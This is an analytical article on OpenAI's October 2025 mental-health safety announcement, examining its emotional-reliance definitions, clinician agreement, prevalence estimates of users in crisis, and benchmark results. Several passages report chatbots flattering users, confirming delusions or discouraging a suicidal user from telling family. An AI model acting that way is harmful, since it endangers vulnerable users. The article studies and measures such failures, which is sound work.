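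OpenAI considers a user's trust in the model relevant to emotional reliance when the user hands over personal decisions. Trusting a wrong answer about tax is reliance, but not emotional reliance. If a user asks whether to leave their boyfriend, the model should help them think it through, and a flat "yes" breaks the rule on real-world ties.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which includes a taxonomy for AI companionship, draws the boundary much more widely than OpenAI does. Its signs of emotional overreliance include trusting the AI's judgement, relying on it for comfort, feeling less need for other people, letting it interpret one's feelings, and feeling grief or panic at losing it. Its category of emotional dependence includes merely acknowledging that the AI brought emotional relief. The widower would count under this taxonomy but, as far as anyone can tell, not under OpenAI's definition.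 Classifiers based on the two definitions could give very different numbers for the same users.

Psychologists usually measure emotional reliance by asking people about it. Phang and colleagues report that the OpenAI–MIT trial used an emotional-dependence scale by Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues and a problematic-use scale by Yu and colleagues. OpenAI's definition draws on both, combining attachment with the harmful consequences that matter in problematic use. A questionnaire can cover life away from the chatbot, including cravings and neglected work, while a classifier can use only the messages. But a classifier can cover vast numbers of conversations and doesn't depend on people being honest about themselves.

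The obvious way to check the new classifiers would be to give the questionnaires to consenting users they flag and to similar users they don't. In 2024, OpenAI compared an earlier set of classifiers with its own short survey, but its October announcement included no such comparison for the new taxonomies.

### What the clinicians did, and how far they agreed

OpenAI drew its clinicians from what it calls the Global Physician Network, nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary-care practitioners, helped in one or more ways. They wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of different models or gave general advice. The figure of 170 therefore doesn't count the clinicians who approved the taxonomies. OpenAI didn't say how many reviewed the definitions, or whether the people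 who rated replies were different from those who had written the ideal ones.

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies as desirable or undesirable, and OpenAI used the ratings to compare models. The raters agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability.

These percentages can make the judgements look more reliable than they are, because two people rating at random would also often agree. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

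Suppose two clinicians rate the same 100 replies, agree on 74, and each reject half. By chance they would both accept 25% of replies (0.5 × 0.5) and both reject another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.48. If each rejects only a fifth, still agreeing on 74, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and kappa falls to (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. Each clinician then rejects 20 replies, but only seven of those replies are the same.

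| Raw agreement | Kappa if each rejects half | Kappa if each rejects a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

*Illustrative calculation. OpenAI has published the range of raw agreement but not the share of replies that its clinicians rejected.*

A kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and one between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate", by a common rule of thumb. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so its clinicians probably rejected many replies, which makes the middle column more likely to apply.

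However, kappa has a known flaw: it can be very low when one answer is rare, even if the raters agree on most cases. Gwet's AC1, which reduces this problem, would give about 0.62 in the example where each clinician rejects a fifth. So 74% agreement could mean anything from poor to good reliability, depending on the formula and the mix of replies. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing a small table of how often both clinicians accepted a reply, both rejected it or disagreed.

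The clinicians' work is still useful, because disagreement of this size matters less in an average over hundreds of replies, provided that the errors don't all lean the same way. For a single borderline reply, though, a second clinician would reach the opposite conclusion about one time in four.

### Attachment, culture and secrecy

Some users think companies should not treat their attachment to a chatbot as a symptom. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, people protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 of these posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* and found attachment to the model as a companion in about 27% of them. About 13%, including some of the same posts, described depending on it for work. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away the plate and insists on knowing what the child wants. Under the taxonomy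 in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, grief at losing the model would itself be a sign of overreliance, so it is hard for users to object without appearing overreliant.

OpenAI can reply that its definition requires harm to the user and that the Model Spec accepts even romantic feelings. This defends the rules for replies well, since they mainly stop the model from claiming a special bond or disparaging the user's friends, and few people would lose much by that. It defends the prevalence estimate less well, because OpenAI's description of what it counted doesn't mention harm. Lai's evidence is also limited. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts over nine days, and people write for an audience on social media. The posts show that some users valued the attachment, but not whether it was good for them.

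The criteria may also be culturally narrow. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that culture affects how people attribute minds to machines. In one study it cites, East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (that objects and natural things have life or spirit) were more willing to attribute thought to robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed. A remark that ChatGPT has a spirit may therefore be a warning sign from one user and ordinary from another. The advice in the Model Spec also makes cultural assumptions. Telling someone that only they can decide whether to end a relationship would sound odd in a family that makes such decisions together.

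OpenAI's best evidence that its criteria work equally well everywhere is the range of its clinicians' experience and the multiple languages covered by its Production Benchmarks, the sets of difficult conversations that include the new tests. But the figure of 60 countries is for the whole clinician network, not just the clinicians who worked on these subjects. OpenAI has not published agreement or test scores by language or country, which would show whether the criteria work equally well across them.

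Both objections are harder to settle because OpenAI keeps its taxonomies secret. Software developer Simon Willison complained in November 2025 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 gave "vanishingly little detail" about the tests beyond names such as "mental health" and "emotional reliance". The definitions OpenAI published in October are one sentence each.

There are reasons to keep some of this private. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, and publishing the conversations could spoil the tests if they ended up in training data. A detailed self-harm taxonomy might also help someone get around the safeguards. These reasons are much weaker for a definition of emotional reliance. As Phang and colleagues note, OpenAI published the full prompts for its earlier emotional classifiers, so it can release criteria without releasing conversations. The company also expects to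 keep revising the taxonomies and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Without their text, outsiders can't tell whether a change in the numbers comes from the users, the model or the definition.

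## How many users are in crisis, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

In its October announcement, OpenAI estimated how many users showed each kind of sign by applying its definitions to real conversations. WIRED reported that this was the company's first such estimate (listed in the AI Incident Database as *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs*, 2025).

### The six figures

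OpenAI published only percentages. Journalists estimated the number of people by multiplying those percentages by ChatGPT's weekly user count, which Sam Altman had given three weeks earlier at OpenAI's developer conference. Willison (2025), who was in the audience, recorded it as "800m+" in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, and Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports the same number. To estimate the number of messages, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* used OpenAI's statement that it handled about 18 billion a week.

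| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

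*Percentages from OpenAI. People at 800 million weekly users; messages at 18 billion a week, as converted by Gizmodo.*

The numbers of people are rougher than they look. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Johannes Heidecke's safety team took the percentages from a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. ChatGPT had fewer users then than when Altman spoke. OpenAI's release notes gave a minimum of 700 million users for late September. With 700 million users, the estimates would be 490,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.05 million in each of the other groups.

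The sample dates from after GPT-5 replaced the more flattering GPT-4o as the default, and most of the crises that reporters and lawyers have described began before then. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people were in trouble when ChatGPT was at its most sycophantic.

Dividing flagged messages by flagged users gives about three a week for each person with signs of psychosis or mania, while the average across all users is roughly 22 messages of any kind. Some of these people will have sent dozens of flagged messages, so OpenAI must have counted many others because of one or two. (The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure doesn't.) One or two messages can be enough to recognise a crisis, but they are also easy to misread, because a novelist, a nursing student or someone worried about a brother's delusions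 might write something very similar.

### Why rare signs are hard to count

In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it faces a trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the system flags. A more sensitive system finds more of the real cases but also raises more false alarms.

The calculation also needs specificity, the share of people without the sign whom the system correctly leaves alone. The share of users that a system flags is then:

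observed share = (recall × true share) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

An estimate of how many users are in crisis includes both real cases and false alarms. When a condition is rare, even a tiny error rate among the many people without it can produce more false alarms than real cases.

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is in crisis, and that a system has 99% recall and 99.9% specificity, which would be excellent for a medical test. Among a million users, 100 are in crisis and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 people. That makes about 1,099 people, or 0.11% of users, which is 11 times the true share. The system's precision is about 9%, so about ten of every eleven people it flags are not in crisis.

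OpenAI used the same one-in-10,000 example to explain why even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It did not publish its own system's recall or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the percentages for errors.

If OpenAI made no correction, its system must have a higher specificity than the one in the example. A system with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users, more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI's specificity would have to be at least 99.93%, and at exactly that level every person flagged would be a false alarm.

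Rearranging the formula gives the true share for any assumed accuracy:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

| Specificity | True share if recall is 50% | True share if recall is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.04% (320,000 people) | 0.02% (180,000) |
| 99.99% | 0.12% (960,000) | 0.07% (530,000) |
| 100% | 0.14% (1.1 million) | 0.08% (620,000) |

*Illustrative calculation for an uncorrected observed share of 0.07%, at 800 million weekly users. OpenAI has not published the accuracy of its system.*

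Raising specificity from 99.95% to 99.99% triples the estimate, and measuring a difference that small requires checking a great many conversations by hand. This is probably what OpenAI meant when it warned that small differences in measurement could significantly change its numbers.

The figures for users are more sensitive to false alarms than those for messages. If a system judged each message separately and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, the mistakes would make up only a tenth of the 0.01% of messages that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. But a typical user sends about 22 messages a week, so if the mistakes fell on different people, they would account for about 0.022% of users, nearly a third of the reported 0.07%. In practice they would probably cluster on certain people, such as the novelist, so fewer users would be wrongly flagged.

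Sampling error is less of a worry, provided the sample was large. In a sample of 100,000 users, OpenAI would expect to find about 70 with signs of psychosis or mania, but chance alone could easily make it 54 or 86. The estimate could therefore fall anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.09%. With a million users, it would range from about 0.065% to 0.075%. OpenAI hasn't given the size of its sample or said which languages it covered.

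Recall is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because the missed cases are among the people nobody flagged. If OpenAI's system found half of the real cases and raised no false alarms, about one in 1,400 of the remaining users would be a real case that it missed. Clinicians would have to read the private chats of 10,000 unflagged users, most of whom were not in crisis, to find about seven missed cases.

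### A method that others can check

Slingshot AI, a smaller company that makes the mental-health support chatbot Ash, has shown how to publish this kind of work. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash from users who had agreed to share their data. The team tuned a language model against clinical psychologists' ratings, then used it to assess each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. They compared the results with those of Ash's safety classifier, the separate software used to detect danger during a chat.

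Two psychologists reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements. For the first 10,000 conversations, one positive verdict in four triggered a review, which favours recall, while for the second 10,000 the team required three, which favours precision. The reviewers found no case of suicide risk where the user went without crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm without suicidal intent where the system did not step in.

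The team measured how often Ash failed, not how many of its users were in crisis. Its task was easier than OpenAI's because people open a mental-health app to talk about their mental health. The reported failure rate of 0.38% among flagged conversations implies that the judge flagged nearly 800 of the 20,000, or about 4%. With so many candidates, false alarms matter much less. No one reviewed the conversations that both the judge and the classifier had passed, so Stamatis and colleagues call their result a lower bound. Most of them work for Slingshot AI, so they too were assessing their own company's product.

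Still, readers can see how the team drew its sample, who checked it and where it might have missed cases. OpenAI could publish the same details about its October estimates without releasing any conversations.

### What the figures leave out

The estimates are for a single week. With 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they are always the same people, to 29 million, if they are different people every week. OpenAI could narrow this range only by following accounts over time, and it has not said whether it does so.

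The three groups also can't be added together, because some users show more than one type of risk, such as both self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI noted this in another footnote, but Gizmodo still added the percentages and got "nearly three million people". The number of people with at least one sign could be from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to almost 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

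Other outlets made different mistakes. Futurism reported that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, which is twice OpenAI's figure and equals the suicide and attachment groups combined. A BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI counts them separately, at more than twice that rate.

OpenAI counted signs of crisis in what people wrote, so the figures don't show how many of them came to harm or got better, or whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's condition, which is what the lawsuits are about. The 0.15% would include someone who wrote about ending their life and then called a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it, as well as someone who wrote the same thing and whom ChatGPT discouraged from telling their family.

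*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate clinical condition, cites the 0.07% figure but notes that it is impossible to tell whether these users had psychosis or delusions associated with AI.

### Are these rates high or low?

Comparing OpenAI's figures with ordinary rates of illness can mislead. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites a report by the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, which is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%.

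The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually safe, because the two figures measure different things. The American figure includes anyone who seriously thought about suicide over a year, while OpenAI's includes only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent in a single week. Young adults have higher rates than most other age groups, and ChatGPT's users are of all ages and live all over the world. Most importantly, a survey asks everyone in its sample, whereas OpenAI can detect only what people type, and most people who think about suicide in a given week probably don't mention it to a chatbot.

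Psychosis is harder to compare because official figures usually describe either new cases or long-term illness. The US National Institute of Mental Health estimates that 15 to 100 people in 100,000 develop psychosis each year, or 0.015% to 0.1%. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 200 (0.5%) has bipolar disorder, the illness most associated with mania, but most of them are not manic in any particular week. OpenAI's 0.07% falls within the first range and well below the second figure, but neither comparison is very informative.

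Suppose 1% of users have an episode of psychosis or mania at some point in the year and each episode lasts four weeks. In any one week, about 0.08% of users would be in an episode (1% × 4/52). The weekly share would be about the same if only 0.15% of users had an episode but each lasted six months. So a weekly rate close to OpenAI's is compatible with yearly rates that differ by a factor of almost seven, even if its system makes no mistakes.

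Surveys that ask people about a diagnosis would also miss some of those at risk. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of "AI psychosis" cases were patients in their first episode. Such people may have no diagnosis to report when the trouble starts. The study suggests who is vulnerable, but it can't show how common the problem is among chatbot users, because a hospital sees only people who seek or are brought to treatment.

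The mix of users is also changing. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites an earlier OpenAI post reporting that, by May 2025, ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. As this continues, American rates will become a worse benchmark. A fair comparison would give the same questionnaire, covering the same week, to a sample of ChatGPT users and a similar sample of non-users.

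There is no official survey of emotional attachment to chatbots to compare with OpenAI's third figure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites the nearest estimate, which covers a much broader behaviour: 8% of British adults use AI for "emotional purposes" each week, more than 50 times OpenAI's 0.15%. The gap is reassuring only if OpenAI's classifiers can distinguish healthy emotional use from unhealthy use.

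### The critics, and OpenAI's caveats

Some clinicians whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed think OpenAI may be understating the risk, given how many people may be prone to delusional thinking. But they are counting people who could become ill, while OpenAI is counting people who already show signs in their messages, so both could be right. The clinicians have a good point about future danger, since a more sycophantic model could affect many people who are not among the 560,000 now.

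A better reason to think the figures are too low is that a person can be deeply deluded and ask ChatGPT only for recipes, or can hide a suicidal plan behind questions that look harmless. But false alarms make the figures too high, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which error is larger. Of the three estimates, the suicide estimate is probably the most likely to undercount people at risk, because it includes only explicit signs. The attachment estimate is the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI's description of it doesn't mention harm.

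Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, pointed out that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users is a lot of people, according to MyJoyOnline. OpenAI told the BBC that the small percentage amounted to a meaningful number of people and that it took the matter seriously.

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI and later criticised the company, responded in an essay for The New York Times the day after the announcement. An abridged version appears in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He called the statistics a small step but objected that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months" (quoted in Deepfake Watch). He wanted the company to report regularly on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do on other safety problems. Adler thought the public needed evidence for Altman's recent claim to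 have mitigated the problem.

This is the most useful of the criticisms, because it is easier to measure whether the share of users in crisis is changing than to measure the share itself. If OpenAI ran the same system on samples from different months, the false alarms would stay roughly constant and largely cancel out when the months were compared. Suppose a system has 90% recall and 99.95% specificity, and the true share of users in crisis falls by half, from 0.04% to 0.02%. The observed share would fall by only about a fifth, from 0.086% to 0.068%. The system would understate the improvement but get the direction right.

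OpenAI's caveats partly answer Adler. It called the numbers an initial analysis and its "current best estimates", and warned that they might change materially as it refined its taxonomies and methods and as user behaviour changed. Such revisions are a reason not to compare estimates from old and new systems, but they don't explain the lack of historical figures, because OpenAI could run a new system on old conversations that it still holds, or run both systems side by side for a while.

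Adler has also argued, as Raicu notes, that AI companies tend to release information that reflects well on them. The subtitle of OpenAI's announcement was about reducing bad responses by 65% to 80%, and the figures on users appeared later in the text. But the company must have known that journalists would convert the percentages of users into numbers of people, and most headlines were about hundreds of thousands of people in crisis. Robin Feldman, a law professor at the University of California, credited OpenAI with sharing the statistics but doubted that a person at risk would heed warnings on a screen.

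City AM's *ChatGPT* argues that OpenAI's use of internal definitions and controlled tests could make things look better than they are. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* blames the wider lack of knowledge largely on intentional opacity by the big technology companies. OpenAI explained the problem of false alarms more clearly than most of the press coverage did, but it left out the numbers needed to calculate how much false alarms affected its estimates.

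### What 2026 added

Platformer hoped OpenAI would release updated data within six months to a year, but OpenAI appears not to have published a second set of estimates by early December 2026. In its February 2026 update on mental health, OpenAI gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users and described tests that simulate long conversations, but did not say how many users showed signs of crisis. In the system card for GPT-5.5 that April, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in typical traffic, but not how many users were in crisis.

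OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published on 7 October 2026, covered how long they used ChatGPT. They averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is a poor guide to the small group of heaviest users, where the earlier research with MIT found most of the emotional use. If the share of teenagers with three-hour sessions was close to 2%, it would also be more than ten times the share of users in any group in the October 2025 estimates.

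A report that Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, released the same day gives a rare outside view of how well OpenAI detects distress. Researchers posing as teenagers used more than a dozen test accounts to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and found that alerts to parents often came late or not at all, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none triggered an alert quickly.

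In a test like this, the researchers know which conversations are dangerous, so they can measure recall directly. But the result applies only to the parental alerts, which depend on human reviewers and a high threshold, so OpenAI may well have detected distress that it did not report. The same approach would work for the system behind the prevalence estimates if OpenAI let outsiders test it.

ChatGPT has kept growing. OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg. Applying the old percentages to 1.2 billion people would give 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other groups, but these would be poor estimates because the models and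 the users have changed since the sample was taken.

Researchers still use the old percentages because they have nothing better. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies them to chatbots in general to estimate the number of dangerous conversations each month. According to the paper, ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025, so any error in applying OpenAI's figures to other companies' products increasingly affects the total.

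Other developers have published little that would help. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, are "affective", which covers emotional support, advice and companionship. Most of these conversations are presumably harmless, and the figure is a share of conversations, not users, so it can't show whether Claude's users are better or worse off than ChatGPT's. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce released a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, using anonymised information from both companies. Transluce used this information to make its simulated conversations more realistic, not to count people in crisis.

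Estimates of much more common behaviour vary widely too. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports that anywhere from 3% to 70% of AI users turn to it for their mental health. They settled on about 27% but warned that the data came from very different sources and lacked standard definitions. Researchers are unlikely to agree more closely on crises, which affect fewer than one in 500 users.

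In *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026, McBain and colleagues proposed that companies report three kinds of conversation separately, according to the medical site epocrates: crises, requests for clinical help, and broader emotional or interpersonal use. All companies would report in the same way, so that outsiders could compare chatbots and follow changes over time. OpenAI's psychosis and suicide figures would fit the crisis category and its attachment figure the emotional or interpersonal one, but it has published nothing comparable on requests for clinical help.

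## What do the new safety tests measure, and how much did the model improve?

The October announcement also covered ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI measured how the 3 October update affected them using automated tests, estimates from live traffic, and ratings by clinicians. All three showed a clear improvement, but the reduction in bad replies ranged from 39% to about 95%, depending on the subject and the method.

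### How a test item works

The two new tests belong to the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI introduced in mid-2025. OpenAI's older tests mostly check whether a model refuses requests for forbidden content. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the conversations in the newer set as much longer, less straightforward and closer to real use. The harder conversations also separate models better. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored within a point or two of its o4-mini model on the older tests but did much better than it on the Production Benchmarks.

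Each test item is a conversation that ends before the assistant's next reply, which the model under test writes. A second language model, the grader, judges whether the reply contains anything OpenAI's policy on the subject forbids. The not_unsafe score is the share of replies that pass, so 0.926 means 92.6% passed.

In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI said that the test conversations are typically very long and that their earlier turns include bad replies from past models. For example, a man might have spent forty messages explaining that his neighbour sends him coded signals, while an older model agreed with him. The tested model has to continue the conversation without agreeing with him.

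The test therefore measures how well a model recovers from another model's mistakes. It is harder than ordinary use because few conversations go so badly wrong, and OpenAI describes the items as closer to a "worst case". It is also too easy in one way, because the model has to get only one reply right. A model could do that and still gradually come to agree with the same user over a hundred messages of its own.

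OpenAI used more than 1,000 conversations for each subject, so chance alone should move a score by no more than about three points.

A pass means only that the reply broke no rule. OpenAI's announcement described what are evidently the same results as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behaviors", which sounds like a higher standard. A cold or useless reply can pass, and so can an overreaction. A model that told every user to see a psychiatrist would probably score very well. To catch overreactions, testers need to include users who don't need help. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test that does this, with simulated users who range from no risk of suicide to immediate risk. Three clinicians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

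The score also gives all failures equal weight, so a reply that is slightly too willing to discuss a delusion counts the same as one that tells the user to act on it.

The test results depend heavily on an automated grader, and OpenAI has not published how often its graders agree with clinicians. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar grader with trained human raters. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the grader and the humans reached 0.73 on whether a reply confirmed a delusion and 0.82 on whether it pointed the user towards help. Agreement was lower, from 0.31 to 0.55, on qualities such as validating emotions or encouraging the user to say more, and the humans did not agree much better with one another. OpenAI's grader is therefore probably more reliable on delusions than on emotional reliance, where a bad reply may differ from a good one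 mainly in tone.

### The results side by side

| Subject | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in live traffic, from August GPT-5 | Clinicians: fall from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (psychosis, mania, delusions) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% | 65% | 39% (n=677) |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% | 65% (all self-harm and suicide) | 52% (n=630, all self-harm and suicide) |
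| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% | as above | as above |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% | about 80% | 42% (n=507) |

*Scores are not_unsafe. Scores, live-traffic estimates and clinicians' results from OpenAI; the fall in failures follows from the scores.*

The August model scored 0.273 on mental health, the lowest score for either model in any of the 13 categories that OpenAI reported, and 0.507 on emotional reliance, the second lowest. The October model improved most in these two areas, which OpenAI had targeted in the update, gaining 65 points on mental health and 47 on emotional reliance. It also improved in ten of the other 11 categories, which include hate, threats and sexual content, but by no more than 13 points in any of them. It scored slightly lower on extremism.

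On a set of short factual questions, the October model gave false answers 52% of the time, up from 49%, which may be a side effect of the update.

The announcement gives different figures for suicide and self-harm, with GPT-5 rising from 77% for the August model to 91% for the October model. The 91% is close to the average of the October model's two scores, but the 77% is below both of the August model's scores, so no weighted average of them could produce it. OpenAI must have used different conversations or a stricter standard for that comparison, but it did not say which.

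OpenAI said it designed these tests so that models would not "saturate" near a perfect score, because a test that every model passes can't show further progress. But the October model already scored 0.976 on the emotional-reliance test when OpenAI first published it. Of the four tests, the model did worst on instructions for self-harm, which OpenAI's safety training had covered since early 2023. It gave a forbidden reply to 11% of those items.

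### Why the three measures disagree

OpenAI's announcement gives rounded mental-health scores of 27% for the older model and 92% for the newer one, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated a drop of only 65% between the same two models.

Part of the gap probably comes from how OpenAI chose the test items. It built them around its existing models' failures, which lowers the older model's score even if a new model is no safer overall. Suppose two models each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 difficult conversations, but only 300 of the failures are the same. A test built from the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second 70%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's case is less extreme, since the August model passed 27% of the items, but the published figures don't show how much of the jump from 27% to 92% comes from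 the choice of items.

The older self-harm tests support this explanation. They existed before the August model, so OpenAI did not build them around its failures to the same extent. On these tests, the old model scores much higher and the new model improves on it by less. They also show a smaller fall in failures than live traffic does, so the automated tests do not always exaggerate the improvement. The live figure for self-harm also includes the effect of "additional safeguards" that OpenAI introduced with the new model.

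OpenAI also applied a stricter standard to live traffic, counting every reply that did "not fully comply" with its taxonomies, while the test counts only forbidden replies. Mistakes in the live measurement could hide some of the improvement. Suppose the true failure rate fell 89%, from 5% to 0.55%, but the measurement wrongly counted 1.5% of good replies as bad. The measured rate would then fall only 68%, from about 6.4% to 2.0%.

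Nobody outside OpenAI knows the failure rate in live traffic, because the company published only the reductions. If the model had given bad replies to 10% of the 1.8 million messages a week that show signs of psychosis or mania, there would have been 180,000 bad replies, and a 65% reduction would leave 63,000. If the rate had been 1%, the same 65% reduction would leave 6,300.

The clinicians used a different baseline, GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. If that was right and the October update then removed 65% of the remaining poor responses, the October model should have given 74% fewer than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found 39% fewer.

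The clinicians may have measured a smaller improvement partly because they judged difficult conversations, where the model could have improved less than in ordinary traffic. They may also be stricter than OpenAI's automated systems. They disagreed with each other on about a quarter of replies, and this inconsistency shrinks the measured difference. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies, they would disagree about that often. If GPT-4o's replies were really bad 50% of the time and the new model's 22%, the clinicians would then report 50% and about 30%, so a true fall of 56% would look like a fall of 39%.

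The samples were also fairly small. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's statement that its experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so each probably counts both models' replies. If the 677 mental-health replies were split evenly between the models, and half of GPT-4o's were bad, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 26% to 50% because of sampling error alone.

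I still give the clinicians' result the most weight as evidence that the model improved, because it is the only one of the three in which people judged the replies.

In August, OpenAI claimed a 25% reduction in failures from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but a GPT-5 model from that month scored 27% on the new test. The two results are compatible because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fail most hard cases. If the same reduction had applied to the new test, GPT-4o would have failed about 97% of the items, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's score.

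### The long-conversation test

OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards could weaken over long exchanges, so it built a separate test for long conversations. Using real-world scenarios, it selected conversations in which a model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". A chart compared the August and October versions on long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The October model was safer, and its safety declined less as conversations grew longer.

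The result is encouraging on the weakness that mattered most in the Raine case, but OpenAI did not define "reliability." If it means that 95% of conversations contained no failure, one difficult conversation in 20 went wrong. If it means that 95% of individual replies were safe, the failure rate per conversation would be higher, because a long conversation gives the model many chances to fail. With 20 risky moments and an independent 5% chance of failure at each, the chance of at least one failure would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real failures are not independent, so this is a rough guide. The test items were also chosen for their difficulty, so they will produce more failures than ordinary long conversations would.

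The chart covers only requests for self-harm instructions. A user who becomes convinced of a delusion, or attached to the chatbot, may never make such a request. OpenAI published no comparable chart for those users, although both problems develop over time.

### Delusions: what outside researchers found

Two teams compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on delusions before the October update, and they came to different conclusions.

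*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. The simulated user begins with loneliness or curiosity, develops a delusion, and finally proposes to act on it. In half of the scenarios the user states the belief and the harmful plan openly, and in the other half the user hides them behind harmless-looking requests. An automated grader scored how far each model confirmed the delusion, from 0 for challenging it to 2 for agreeing with it or elaborating on it. GPT-4o averaged 1.08 and GPT-5 averaged 0.42. GPT-5 also did better at refusing harmful requests, scoring 0.41 against 0.81 for GPT-4o (lower is better). It suggested outside help 3.75 times per scenario out of a possible six, against 1.75 for GPT-4o.

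Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was safer than GPT-5 in the test, averaging 0.26 for confirming delusions and 0.03 for enabling harm. The models as a group did much worse when the user's intentions were hidden, as they often are in real life.

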